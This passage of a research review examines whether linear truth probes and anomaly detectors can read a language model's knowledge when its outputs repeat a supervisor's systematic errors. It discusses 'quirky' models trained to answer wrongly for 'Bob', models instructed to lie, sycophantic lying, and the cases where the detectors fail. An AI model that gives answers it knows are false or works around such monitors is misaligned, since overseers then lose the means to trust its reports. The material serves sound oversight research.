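Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including that of Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated transfer. They give three possible reasons: their own study measured difficulty by model performance instead of human standards, used ten difficulty levels instead of two or three, and covered more kinds of tasks. The measure of difficulty probably matters. If a set that humans rate as hard contains many questions that are easy for models, a model trained on easy questions has to generalize less than the human ratings suggest.

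The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the groups used different measures. Suppose a model answers 40% of some hard questions correctly before training, 43% after training on easy questions and 44% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovers 75% of the gap. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 3 points, which looks like weak transfer. They left out tests on the training bin, so their results lack the ceiling needed to calculate the gap recovered. The results would really conflict only if hard data helped much more than easy data, and the larger gains between neighbouring bins suggest that it sometimes does.

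Probing leaves a model's weights unchanged, but full finetuning changes all of them, so training on one narrow bin can damage abilities the model already had. Some of the losses that Kordi and colleagues measured may therefore not occur with probes, although a probe can still learn a direction that stops working on harder questions.

A question's difficulty for humans determines whether the firm's engineers can label it, while its difficulty for the model determines whether the activations are likely to contain the answer. Hase and colleagues' split is more relevant to premise 2, but a split by model difficulty better indicates where premise 1 could fail. Neither study shows what happens to the direction in activation space as questions get harder.

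### From recalling a fact to counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues (2026) studied that direction by increasing the number of steps while keeping the required knowledge almost fixed. They built six factual tasks from the same facts about cities, and three arithmetic tasks with one, two or three operations.

| Task | Example of a true statement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France | One fact |
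| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | One fact and a negation |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | A count over two cities |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany | A count over five cities |
| F5 | A similar statement about two countries and six cities | Two counts |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One operation |
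| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two operations |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Three operations |

Each task has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. The false equations are wrong by between 1 and 10, so a rough estimate is often not enough to spot them. Poulis and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe on 70% of the statements in each task and tested it on the rest and on the other tasks. They did this at every layer of four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

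Probes fitted on F3 separated true from false F3 statements almost perfectly, and from about the same early layers as for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model does not count in F3, because it can treat a list of two cities as two separate facts. Probes fitted on F4 were less accurate even on F4, and their scores peaked only in later layers. To find out where the change happens, they made versions with three and four cities. The AUROC fell as soon as the list had three cities and then hardly changed up to five, so the task seems to require a different kind of computation once the shortcut stops working.

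Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Probes worked well on equations with one operation, less well with two and worst with three. A probe fitted on A2 had an AUROC below 0.65 on A3.

The wording around a statement also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions found in the two settings were almost at right angles in many layers, and probes fitted on plain statements sometimes failed badly on the same statements in question form. A probe can therefore fail on a new set of questions because the prompt has changed, even if the questions are no harder. If the textbook statements are plain sentences and the claims in the argument follow a request to verify them, the firm should first put both in the same form.

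Asking the model to judge correctness improved some kinds of transfer. A probe fitted on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks F0 to F2 with plain statements, and 1.0 with the question added. A probe fitted on two-operation equations transferred weakly to F0–F2 from plain statements but reached 0.96 with the instructions. Adding an irrelevant sentence or "Read the following sentence" did not have the same effect. The gains were all on simple facts, and transfer to F4 and F5 stayed poor with every prompt.

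### Truth along another direction, or no readable truth

A probe fitted on easy questions may score low on hard ones for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. The activations may encode the answer along a direction that the easy questions do not reveal. Or a linear probe may be unable to read the answer from the activations, whichever questions it is fitted on. Fitting another probe on labelled hard questions helps distinguish these cases.

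The scores of 0.57 and 0.82 that illustrated premise 2 both come from F4, the first from a probe fitted on F3 and the second from one fitted on F4. With 600 test statements, the sampling error is about ±0.05, so the difference is much larger than chance would explain. If guessing is the floor and the F4 probe is the ceiling, the F3 probe recovered

(0.57 − 0.50) / (0.82 − 0.50) ≈ 22%

of the gap. Compared with its score of almost 1.0 on F3, the F3 probe lost about 0.43 on F4. Roughly 0.18 of this is a loss that the F4 probe suffers as well, because truth is harder to read from F4 statements. The other 0.25 comes from using the wrong direction. So premise 1 holds in part for F4, while premise 2 mostly fails.

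A single direction can work for both easy and hard questions even when a probe fitted on the easy ones does not find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this point about transfer between different kinds of truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Suppose again that activations consist of two numbers, and that truth shifts easy statements by (1, 0) and hard ones by (0, 1), while falsehood shifts them by (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A probe fitted on easy statements has the direction (1, 0) and gives every hard statement a score of 0. The direction (1, 1), which partly overlaps with (1, 0), gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1, whether easy or hard. To find (1, 1), the firm needs some labelled hard statements, or easy ones varied enough to include the second kind of shift.

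On arithmetic with three operations (A3), however, a probe fitted on A3 itself reached only 0.59 with the prompt "Is the following correct?", with a sampling error of about ±0.06. Since even labelled A3 statements barely help, there is very little for a probe fitted on easier questions to recover. Arithmetic probes are unlikely to miss the truth in general, because a probe fitted on A2 reached 0.96 on simple facts with the same prompt.

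The result for A3 has several possible explanations. The model may not have computed the answer by the end of the equation, in which case premise 1 fails. Or it may have computed the answer but represent it at an earlier token or in a form that no linear probe can read. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token and acknowledge both possibilities. They did not check whether the models could answer the questions correctly, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They also fitted 4,096 weights on only 700 equations, so more data might help, although the same amount was enough for equations with one operation. The 0.59 figure is for one prompt and may not hold for others.

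Another clue is that truth contributes little to the activations on the harder tasks. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variation in activations for F0, 1.1% for F4 and 0.5% for A3. A small share leaves more room for other salient features to influence a probe, although the probe still worked well on A1, where the share was only 1%.

If truth lies along another direction, labelled hard questions or more varied easy ones could improve the probe. If truth is not linearly readable, more labels will not help much, and the firm would have to try other layers or tokens, a nonlinear probe or a more capable system. The firm might also have the system write out its intermediate steps and then read the activations. Poulis and colleagues did not test models that reason in this way or models larger than 9 billion parameters, so the three-city boundary they found probably does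 not apply to current frontier models. They also could not fully separate the effect of the number of steps from that of statement length, because harder statements were longer.

The firm has no labels for the claims in the argument, so it cannot run the comparison that would separate these explanations on those claims, but it could run the comparison on the hardest questions its engineers can still label. If a probe fitted on textbook statements fails on those questions and one fitted on the harder questions succeeds, the firm has a reason to distrust the textbook direction on the argument too.

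### Transfer between subjects and tasks

The firm's argument probably differs from the textbook statements in subject and format as well as difficulty. Experiments on this kind of transfer give mixed results, but the variety of the data used to fit the probe seems to matter a great deal.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, fitted a logistic-regression probe to Llama-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often answer wrongly. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then fitted a probe on about 40 datasets covering many tasks, but none of the test tasks, and average accuracy on the same eight datasets rose to 69%. When they also included training data from the test datasets, it rose to 79%. The probe trained only on other tasks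 therefore achieved about 60% of the last probe's improvement over the TruthfulQA probe.

The number of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. Ten examples from each dataset gave about the same accuracy as 800. This would suggest that the firm label a few statements on each of many topics instead of thousands about voltages. However, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed threshold, so the TruthfulQA probe's failure may come partly from an overall shift in the activations, and the probe may have ranked answers better than its 54% accuracy suggests.

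Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes fitted on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on exam questions from 57 subjects than probes fitted on exam questions. The simple statements were single facts from six topics, including statements with "not", and the model was Llama-3.1-8B. The same probes also worked on trivia questions and on statements joined by "and" or "or". If hard questions are varied and the labelled sample is limited, a probe fitted on them may be a poor ceiling, in which case a probe fitted on easy questions can recover more than 100% of the gap.

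The probe was moderately useful for filtering answers. Bao and colleagues had the model answer trivia questions many times and kept only the answers that the probe scored as more likely true than false. They kept 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. Transfer also depended on the model. Probes fitted on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions in all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient because 0.5 is chance, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

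In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a harder test. They had models answer questions and fitted probes to predict which answers were correct. Each false answer was one the model gave itself, so the model is more likely to treat it as true than a falsehood supplied by a researcher. This is closer to the firm's case, because the firm wants to check claims made by its own AI system.

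Their seven datasets included general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and mathematics. Probes transferred well between three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Probes with more similar directions tended to work better on each other's questions. Azizian and colleagues describe most of the directions as nearly orthogonal (at right angles) because their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, was below 0.5. That description is too strong for some pairs. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, as in their main model, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so two directions with a similarity of 0.4 would still be much more alike than random ones.

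A probe fitted on six of the datasets together still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on that dataset, and so did the best weighted sum of the six separate directions. One probe fitted on all seven did almost as well as a separate probe for each, and about as well as the sum of the seven directions. This resembles the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which one direction could work for both kinds of statements, but fitting on the easy kind alone did not find it.

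The contrast with Liu and colleagues arises partly because the two groups compared different things. Liu and colleagues emphasise how much better 40 datasets are than one, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise how much worse six datasets are than the right one. In both cases, labels from the test task still helped. The 40 datasets may be varied enough to reveal directions that six do not, but the two groups also used different models, activations and kinds of false answers.

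A firm that expects poor transfer could accept only answers with very high scores. Azizian and colleagues tried this, using several known tasks to set a threshold for an unseen one and aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. The ordinary threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and much more on some tasks. The most cautious method they tried cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers. Even that method depends on the new task resembling the known ones closely enough for the threshold to carry over, and the firm has no labels to check this.

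## Models trained to repeat a supervisor's systematic errors

Premise 3 is that a probe's reading stays correct where the model's output repeats the supervisor's errors. The easy-to-hard experiments cannot test this, because they did not train any model to give answers it could have known were wrong. A test needs a model that can work out the right answer but reliably gives a wrong one, on questions whose answers the researchers know. Mallen and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) built such models and called them "quirky" because each one makes systematic errors only when a certain name appears in the prompt.

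### Alice and Bob

Every question has two possible answers and comes with a name. The model has learned to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a fixed rule that is plausible but wrong when the name is Bob. Bob represents a supervisor who makes systematic errors, and on his questions the model behaves like a system rewarded in training for agreeing with him.

Mallen and colleagues finetuned eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models. Five of the datasets contain arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition (in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock). The other seven cover capital cities, the hemispheres of cities, populations, authors, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another).

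For example, suppose Bob makes the first digit of every sum one too high, and judges that sentence A follows from sentence B whenever B contains all of A's words.

| Question | Correct answer (given for Alice) | Answer given for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Is 37 + 15 = 52? | Yes | No |
| Is 37 + 15 = 62? | No | Yes |
| Is 37 + 15 = 55? | No | No |
| Does "the doctor thanked the lawyer" follow from "the lawyer thanked the doctor"? | No | Yes |
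| Does "the lawyer smiled" follow from "the lawyer smiled and left"? | Yes | Yes |

Bob's answers match the truth on some questions and contradict it on others, so reversing them all would not recover the truth. A probe has to find information in the activations that is missing from the output.

When the name is Bob, the model can answer without working out the correct sum, and a probe couldn't find that sum in a model that skipped this step. The course of training suggests that quirky models don't skip it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained new quirky models from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models often learned to answer correctly first, and only later learned to treat Bob's questions differently. They may therefore apply Bob's rule as an exception on top of their ordinary processing of the question.

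### From Alice's questions to Bob's

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's questions, where the model's output and the truth agree, and always scored the probes against the correct answers. As before, easy and hard questions are the easiest and hardest quarters of a dataset.

| Fitted on | Tested on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | The model's output stops following the truth |
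| Alice, easy | Alice, hard | The questions get harder |
| Alice, easy | Bob, hard | Both |

The transfer from Alice to Bob tests premise 3 on its own. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. So the direction that separates true from false when the model answers correctly mostly still separates them when the model switches to Bob's rule.

The transfer from Alice's easy questions to Alice's hard ones doesn't involve Bob, so it resembles the experiments of Hase and colleagues. It serves mainly as a control here. If a probe fails on Bob's hard questions, this transfer helps show whether difficulty alone could explain the failure.

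The transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones is the closest to the engineering firm's situation. The firm can label only easy questions, and it needs the probe on hard questions where the system may repeat the engineers' mistakes. Here the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of

0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79

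Suppose the firm scores a dozen claims, one of which is false. With an AUROC of 0.79, an average of about 2.4 of the eleven true claims would score below the false one. That average would be about 5.2 at the floor and about 1.4 at the ceiling. The engineers could use the scores to decide which claims to check first, but they could not rely on the probe to pick out the false one.

The probe's AUROC of 0.79 is about 0.21 short of a perfect ranking. Most of that shortfall, 0.13, comes from truth that even the ceiling probe could not detect. The remaining 0.08 or so comes from the move to harder questions and to Bob.

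The floor of 0.53 is the score of a probe fitted to Bob's labels, so on average Bob's opinion of a hard question is almost no guide to the truth. A probe that only tracked the model's output would also score near 0.53. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, by contrast, the model tells a rival the exact opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracks the output has an AUROC near 0. The same fault would be harder to recognise on Bob's questions, because a score near 0.5 could also mean that the probe has found nothing.

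The fall from 89% to 75% only roughly measures the effect of the added difficulty, because the two percentages are shares of different gaps, one for Bob's questions in general and one for the hard quarter.

### Which layer to read

The layer partly determines whether a probe fitted on Alice's questions finds the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. The last layer has to produce the next token, so on Bob's questions the late activations must contain Bob's answer in some form. This constraint is weaker in the middle layers.

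The earlier calculation with a and b applies here if b stands for the effect of the upcoming output instead of the supervisor's belief. Suppose truth shifts a middle-layer activation by 2 and the upcoming output does not affect it yet. On a true statement that the model will call false, the score 2a² − 2b² is 8, so the probe correctly labels the statement true. If truth shifts a late activation by 1 and the output shifts it by 3, the score is −16, and the probe labels the same statement false, as Bob would. Both probes would be perfect on Alice's questions.

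Mallen and colleagues therefore used a rule that favours early layers. They measured how well the probe at each layer did on held-out questions of the same kind as its fitting data, and chose the first layer where

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

They call this the earliest informative layer. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, the rule selects the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.956. The firm could use this rule because it requires no labels for hard questions and no examples of the system repeating a mistake.

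The rule gives up a little accuracy on the questions at hand to stay further from the output. Mallen and colleagues found that probes usually tracked the model's knowledge instead of its output, especially in the middle layers. In later work, Jayabahu reports that probes fitted on an ally's questions also gave the true answer in middle layers and reversed only in later ones. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested two models instructed to lie and found that probes predicted the instructed answer best at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper suggests that the model keeps the facts and that later layers change only the choice of token. The probing result is weaker evidence than this claim needs, because the instructed lie is the opposite of the truth, so anything that predicts one also predicts the other.

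Using an early layer is also risky. For plain statements about cities, the rule would choose a layer at about the depth where the probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked statements containing "not" backwards. They traced this to two directions, only one of which reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%, but by the middle layers the stable direction was stronger.

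How well the rule works depends on how varied the data is, so the firm could reduce this problem by including negated statements in its fitting data. A probe at layer 4 would then do worse on the held-out statements, and the same rule would pick a deeper layer.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a related problem with choosing layers by validation score. For two existing deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, its general validation procedure, which differs from the rule above, chose layers 4 and 5. At those layers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.47 on the model's own answers. One probe improved to 0.86 at layer 22, but the other fell to 0.20 at layer 36, so a deeper layer isn't a safe default either.

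### Twelve datasets behind one average

The 75% average combines very different results. The recovery of −93% on capital cities means little because the floor and ceiling are only 0.04 apart, so an error of 0.02 in the probe's AUROC changes the share of the gap recovered by 50 percentage points. With the average gap, the same error changes it by about 6 points. The percentage for the "authors" dataset means equally little because its floor is also close to its ceiling.

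These two datasets barely test premise 3. If a probe fitted to Bob's labels ranks the correct answers almost as well as a probe fitted to correct labels, following Bob hardly differs from following the truth. The evidence for premise 3 comes from the other ten datasets, half of which are arithmetic.

The large share of arithmetic matters because the firm's argument is mostly prose. A wrong sum differs from a right one in a precise way, and the model may compute both in much the same steps. It is harder to say what a model would compute when it repeats an engineer's vague assumption about backup systems. The results on inference, sentiment and science questions are therefore more relevant to the firm than the overall average, although the errors in each of those datasets also follow a single rule.

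EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, also used them to test a probing method that asks for similar scores on paraphrases of the same statement. On the transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, most variants worked well at the earliest informative layer. Averaging over all layers hides this, because the best settings then reached an AUROC of only 0.648, against 0.63 for plain difference-in-means. The group concluded that the extra requirements brought no convincing improvement. These probes were applied to the activations at the answer token, which the finetuning had not prepared the models for, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.79 above. But the small differences between methods suggest that the choice of layer matters more than the choice of fitting procedure.

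EleutherAI scored each question by the difference between the two texts of a contrast pair, averaged over paraphrases, and reports that taking the difference was often necessary for good results. Anything that shifts both texts equally, such as the name Bob or the difficulty of the question, cancels out. This may partly explain why contrast pairs did best for Mallen and colleagues.

Mallen and colleagues also tested probes that need no labels, including contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction that gives opposite answers complementary scores. These probes did worse when fitted on all the data than on the easy data alone, even though they can use hard questions that nobody has labelled. This is possibly because a wider mixture of questions adds other prominent differences, which a method without labels can pick up instead of truth.

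### Flagging answers that come about in an unusual way

A firm might also settle for a warning that the system has reached an answer in an unusual way. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, measures how much the system's internal processing of a new question differs from its processing of trusted examples, such as easy questions it answers correctly.

Mallen and colleagues applied it to the outputs of their probes. For each of Alice's easy questions they collected the scores from probes at different layers into a list x, then calculated the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary together. The anomaly score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance D from the trusted examples, where

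D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This distance is large when a combination of scores is unusual, even if each score is ordinary. Suppose the scores from a middle-layer probe and a late-layer probe each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted questions, with a correlation of 0.9. A new question that scores 1.5 on both probes has a distance of about 1.5. If it instead scores 1.5 on the middle-layer probe and −1.5 on the late-layer one, the distance is about 6.7. A model that represents the truth in its middle layers and Bob's answer in its late ones would produce this kind of disagreement.

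On the quirky models, the method's anomaly scores separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Because the AUROC measures that separation, the firm cannot tell from a high score whether a claim is true. A high score would only give the engineers a reason to examine how the system arrived at the claim.

Every trusted question mentions Alice, so Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors could succeed just by responding to the absence of her name. They replaced Alice with 16 names that call for correct answers, and Bob with 16 that call for the wrong rule. The trusted examples used four of the names that replaced Alice, and the test used the other twelve together with twelve of the names that replaced Bob. With Mistral 7B and a detector based on raw activations, detection became much harder on many datasets and easier only on modular addition.

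This weakens the case for the 0.95 result without refuting it. A list of truth-probe scores contains much less information about names than the full activations do, so the original method may have relied on the name less than the many detectors Johnston and colleagues compared did. Their results varied widely between models and datasets. The table shows AUROCs for four datasets, both averaged over detectors and for the best detector.

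| Dataset | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best scores overstate what a firm could expect, since it would have to choose a detector before knowing which one works. The population results should also be read with caution, because with the name Alice the correct answer was always "true" on the easy questions and always "false" on the hard test questions. The failure is clearer on the sentiment dataset, where Llama learned to treat the two kinds of names differently but most detectors barely detected the difference.

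Llama's scores were also low on inference, science questions and hemispheres because it did not properly learn the wrong rule on those tasks, which left little for a detector to find. But EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that Llama was still clearly quirky overall. The group stopped prioritizing anomaly detection after these discouraging results.

Anomaly detection worked well only where the Alice-like and Bob-like questions were far apart in activation space. Anomaly detectors and truth probes could therefore be useful in different cases. If a model processes Bob's questions much as it does Alice's, an anomaly detector has little difference to detect, but a truth probe fitted on Alice's questions is more likely to work on Bob's.

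The detectors also seem to respond more to the rule a model is using than to false answers. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and 0.79 where it gives a wrong one. This is an advantage for some purposes, because a faulty method deserves attention even when it happens to produce the right answer, but it also means that many flagged answers would be correct. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements might have responded more directly to falsehood, but it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral and was no better than guessing on addition.

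More fundamentally, anomaly detection requires errors to come from a different process than correct answers. Bob's rule meets this requirement by design, but the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues answers every question as a person would, so the same process produces its correct answers to easy questions and its wrong answers to hard ones. If the firm's system worked this way, the detector would not flag its answer about the grid.

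### How much the quirky models resemble the firm's system

The quirky models are the most direct evidence for premise 3. They show that a linear probe fitted only on cases where the model answers correctly can still find the correct answer when the model outputs a systematic error. Several features of the experiment make the correct answer easier to find than it would be for the firm.

Quirky models differ from a system that a firm trains on its engineers' approval in that their prompts include a name. A quirky model must give the correct answer when the prompt names Alice and Bob's answer when it names Bob, so it has a reason to represent the two answers separately. The firm's system has no such cue for when to give the correct answer. Its training rewarded whatever the engineers approved of, so it may never have needed the correct answer on questions they get wrong.

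The finetuning can also help keep the truth available on hard questions. Johnston and colleagues trained their models on questions of every difficulty, including hard ones that the models had to answer correctly for Alice-like names. Nobody can train the firm's system this way on uncheckable questions, because that would require knowing the answers.

Bob's errors follow one simple rule across a whole dataset, and he applies it every time. Real supervisors have many overlapping misconceptions, and the model may have absorbed some of them from the same texts that misled the supervisors. If the model has learned a misconception as a fact, it may have no separate representation of the truth, in which case premise 1 fails along with premise 3.

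*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests probes on sycophantic lying, in which a model goes along with what the user believes. This kind of error is less artificial than an arithmetic rule and closer to repeating a supervisor's mistake. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes fitted on any one of five ordinary kinds of truth transferred to the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lying. A probe fitted on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lying, did well, so the information was in the activations. The firm could not easily fit such a probe, because it would need labelled examples of its system agreeing with errors that the engineers do not know they make.

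The quirky models also learned their errors late and through light finetuning. Mallen and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weight matrix W alone and adds a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

The matrices B and A are long and thin. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. Such a correction can change the model's output while leaving its representation of facts largely intact. Mallen and colleagues also ran checks on the finetuning method and the wording of the prompts, which help test whether the results are specific to LoRA or to one template. In every case, however, the model had learned its facts long before the finetuning that introduced Bob.

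More thorough training can change the activations more. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared several ways of making Llama 3.3 70B assert falsehoods, and measured how much each one raised the truth-probe scores of those falsehoods. The scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

| Training | Shift towards "true" |
|---|---|
| LoRA finetuning on 300 answers in the voice of a historical person | +0.05 |
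| A longer character training, with a written worldview and self-descriptions | +0.12 |
| Finetuning that makes a model broadly misaligned | +0.28 |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the first two concern false claims that the historical person would have believed, while the last concerns false claims about historical atrocities and those responsible for them. Still, light finetuning changed the model's outputs but hardly changed the probe's readings, as in the quirky models. The misaligned model's truth direction had also rotated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the direction before training. The firm could refit its probe after each round of training to account for such a rotation, but refitting would not help where the model has come to represent a falsehood as true.

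The firm's system could resemble any of these cases, depending on how long and how strongly its training rewarded agreement with the engineers. Months of reinforcement learning on their approval could leave the system's representation of the facts intact, as in the first row, or gradually erase it, and neither study measured which happens.

Mallen and colleagues' base models are small and old by current standards, which also limits the evidence. Results could be better or worse with more capable models. These contain more knowledge, which should raise the highest accuracy a probe could reach, but they might also represent a supervisor's beliefs in more detail. Johnston and colleagues had more trouble detecting anomalies in Llama 3.1 8B than in the less capable Mistral 7B, though with only two models, the difference may have nothing to do with capability.

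Finally, the probes in these transfers learned only from correct labels. Bob's mistakes appeared only in the model's output on the test questions. But the firm's engineers supply the labels themselves, and their tendency to overlook shared power supplies, which the system learned from them, would affect those labels too.

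## Labels that contain the supervisor's mistakes

Premise 4 is that the truth fits the probe's training data better than its rivals do. When the labels on easy questions are correct, the truth and the supervisor's beliefs can fit them equally well. Wrong labels can make the supervisor's beliefs fit better, and how easily this happens depends on both the number of mistakes and whether they follow a pattern.

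### Random slips and consistent mistakes

Suppose the firm's engineers know the right answers but sometimes click the wrong button. The fitting data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, and a random fraction e of the labels is wrong. The statements labelled true then have an average activation of (1 − e)μ₁ + eμ₀, and those labelled false have an average of (1 − e)μ₀ + eμ₁. Difference-in-means subtracts one from the other:

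w = (1 − 2e)(μ₁ − μ₀)

With 20% wrong labels, w is 60% as long as it would be with correct ones, but it points the same way and ranks statements identically. The sampling noise in w stays about the same while w gets shorter, so the firm needs about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels to estimate the direction as reliably.

Mistakes that follow a belief have a different effect. Suppose again that truth shifts an activation by a or −a along one axis, and the supervisor's belief shifts it by b or −b along another. If the engineers always label according to their beliefs, and are wrong about a fraction e of both the true and the false statements, then

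w = (2(1 − 2e)a, 2b)

The mistakes shorten the truth part of w but leave the belief part at full length, because the belief always matches the labels. A hard statement that is true but that the engineers think is false now scores 2(1 − 2e)a² − 2b². The table gives this score for a = 1.2 and b = 1. A positive score means the probe is right.

| Share of wrong labels | Score if the errors are random slips | Score if the errors follow a belief |
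|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.53 | −0.27 |

In the middle column, the engineers' beliefs about the fitting data are all correct, and the only wrong labels come from misclicks. More labels of the same kind would not change the last column. Logistic regression is even more vulnerable. The belief axis perfectly separates the labels used for the last column, so with no penalty on large weights, the fit moves towards that axis alone, even if only 1% of the labels are wrong.

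Automatic graders can also introduce consistent errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) fits probes on stored labels that mark some correct answers as incorrect. The labels also mark an answer as incorrect whenever the automatic grader could not parse it. A probe can match labels like these more closely by detecting unusual formatting.

### Weak models as supervisors

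The best-known experiments on faulty labels use a weak language model in place of the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then finetuned a larger model on those labels and scored it against the correct answers. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

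The larger model almost always ended up more accurate than its supervisor, but how much of the gap it recovered depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain finetuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some pairs closer in size |
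| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The preference task is the closest to training a system on human approval, and it had the poorest recovery.

Burns and colleagues also ran the language experiments with linear probes, freezing both models and fitting only a linear classifier on each one's final activations. The results followed the same pattern as finetuning, with somewhat lower accuracy. Their image experiments show that a linear probe can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, labelled 40,000 pictures, and the researchers used those labels to fit linear probes on two newer models that had never trained on image labels. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2%, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% for probes fitted on correct labels, so they recovered 58% and 42% of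 the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that of the probes fitted on correct labels.

The researchers also found that finetuning the model on the weak labels, despite their errors, made the right answers easier to read from its activations. On a subset of the language datasets, probes fitted on correct labels averaged 72% without this finetuning and 78% after it. But fitting these probes required correct labels, which the firm lacks for its hard questions.

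### How far the strong model copied its supervisor

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the two gave the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. Both can be right on at most 70% of questions, so if they agree on 80%, they give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. After plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had copied some errors.

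The student copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered on the language datasets by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the peak.

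Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to human supervisors. There was no particular reason for their models to represent a small language model's mistakes, while future models will probably be good at predicting people's mistakes, so the results may be too optimistic.

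### The same accuracy with different mistakes

To test this worry, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error. In one experiment, which used only linear probes, they recorded a model's activations on science questions and fitted a weak probe on only the first k numbers of each activation. They used this probe to label 13,000 new questions, then fitted a stronger probe on those labels. The stronger probe had access to all the numbers, so it could reproduce the weak one exactly.

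With these labels, the stronger probe was hardly more accurate than the weak one. When the researchers instead took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the weak probe's labels, the stronger probe became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a weak probe that used 300 numbers. The stronger probe then roughly matched that weak probe's accuracy because it averaged out the random errors and kept the consistent ones, as the calculation with a and b would suggest.

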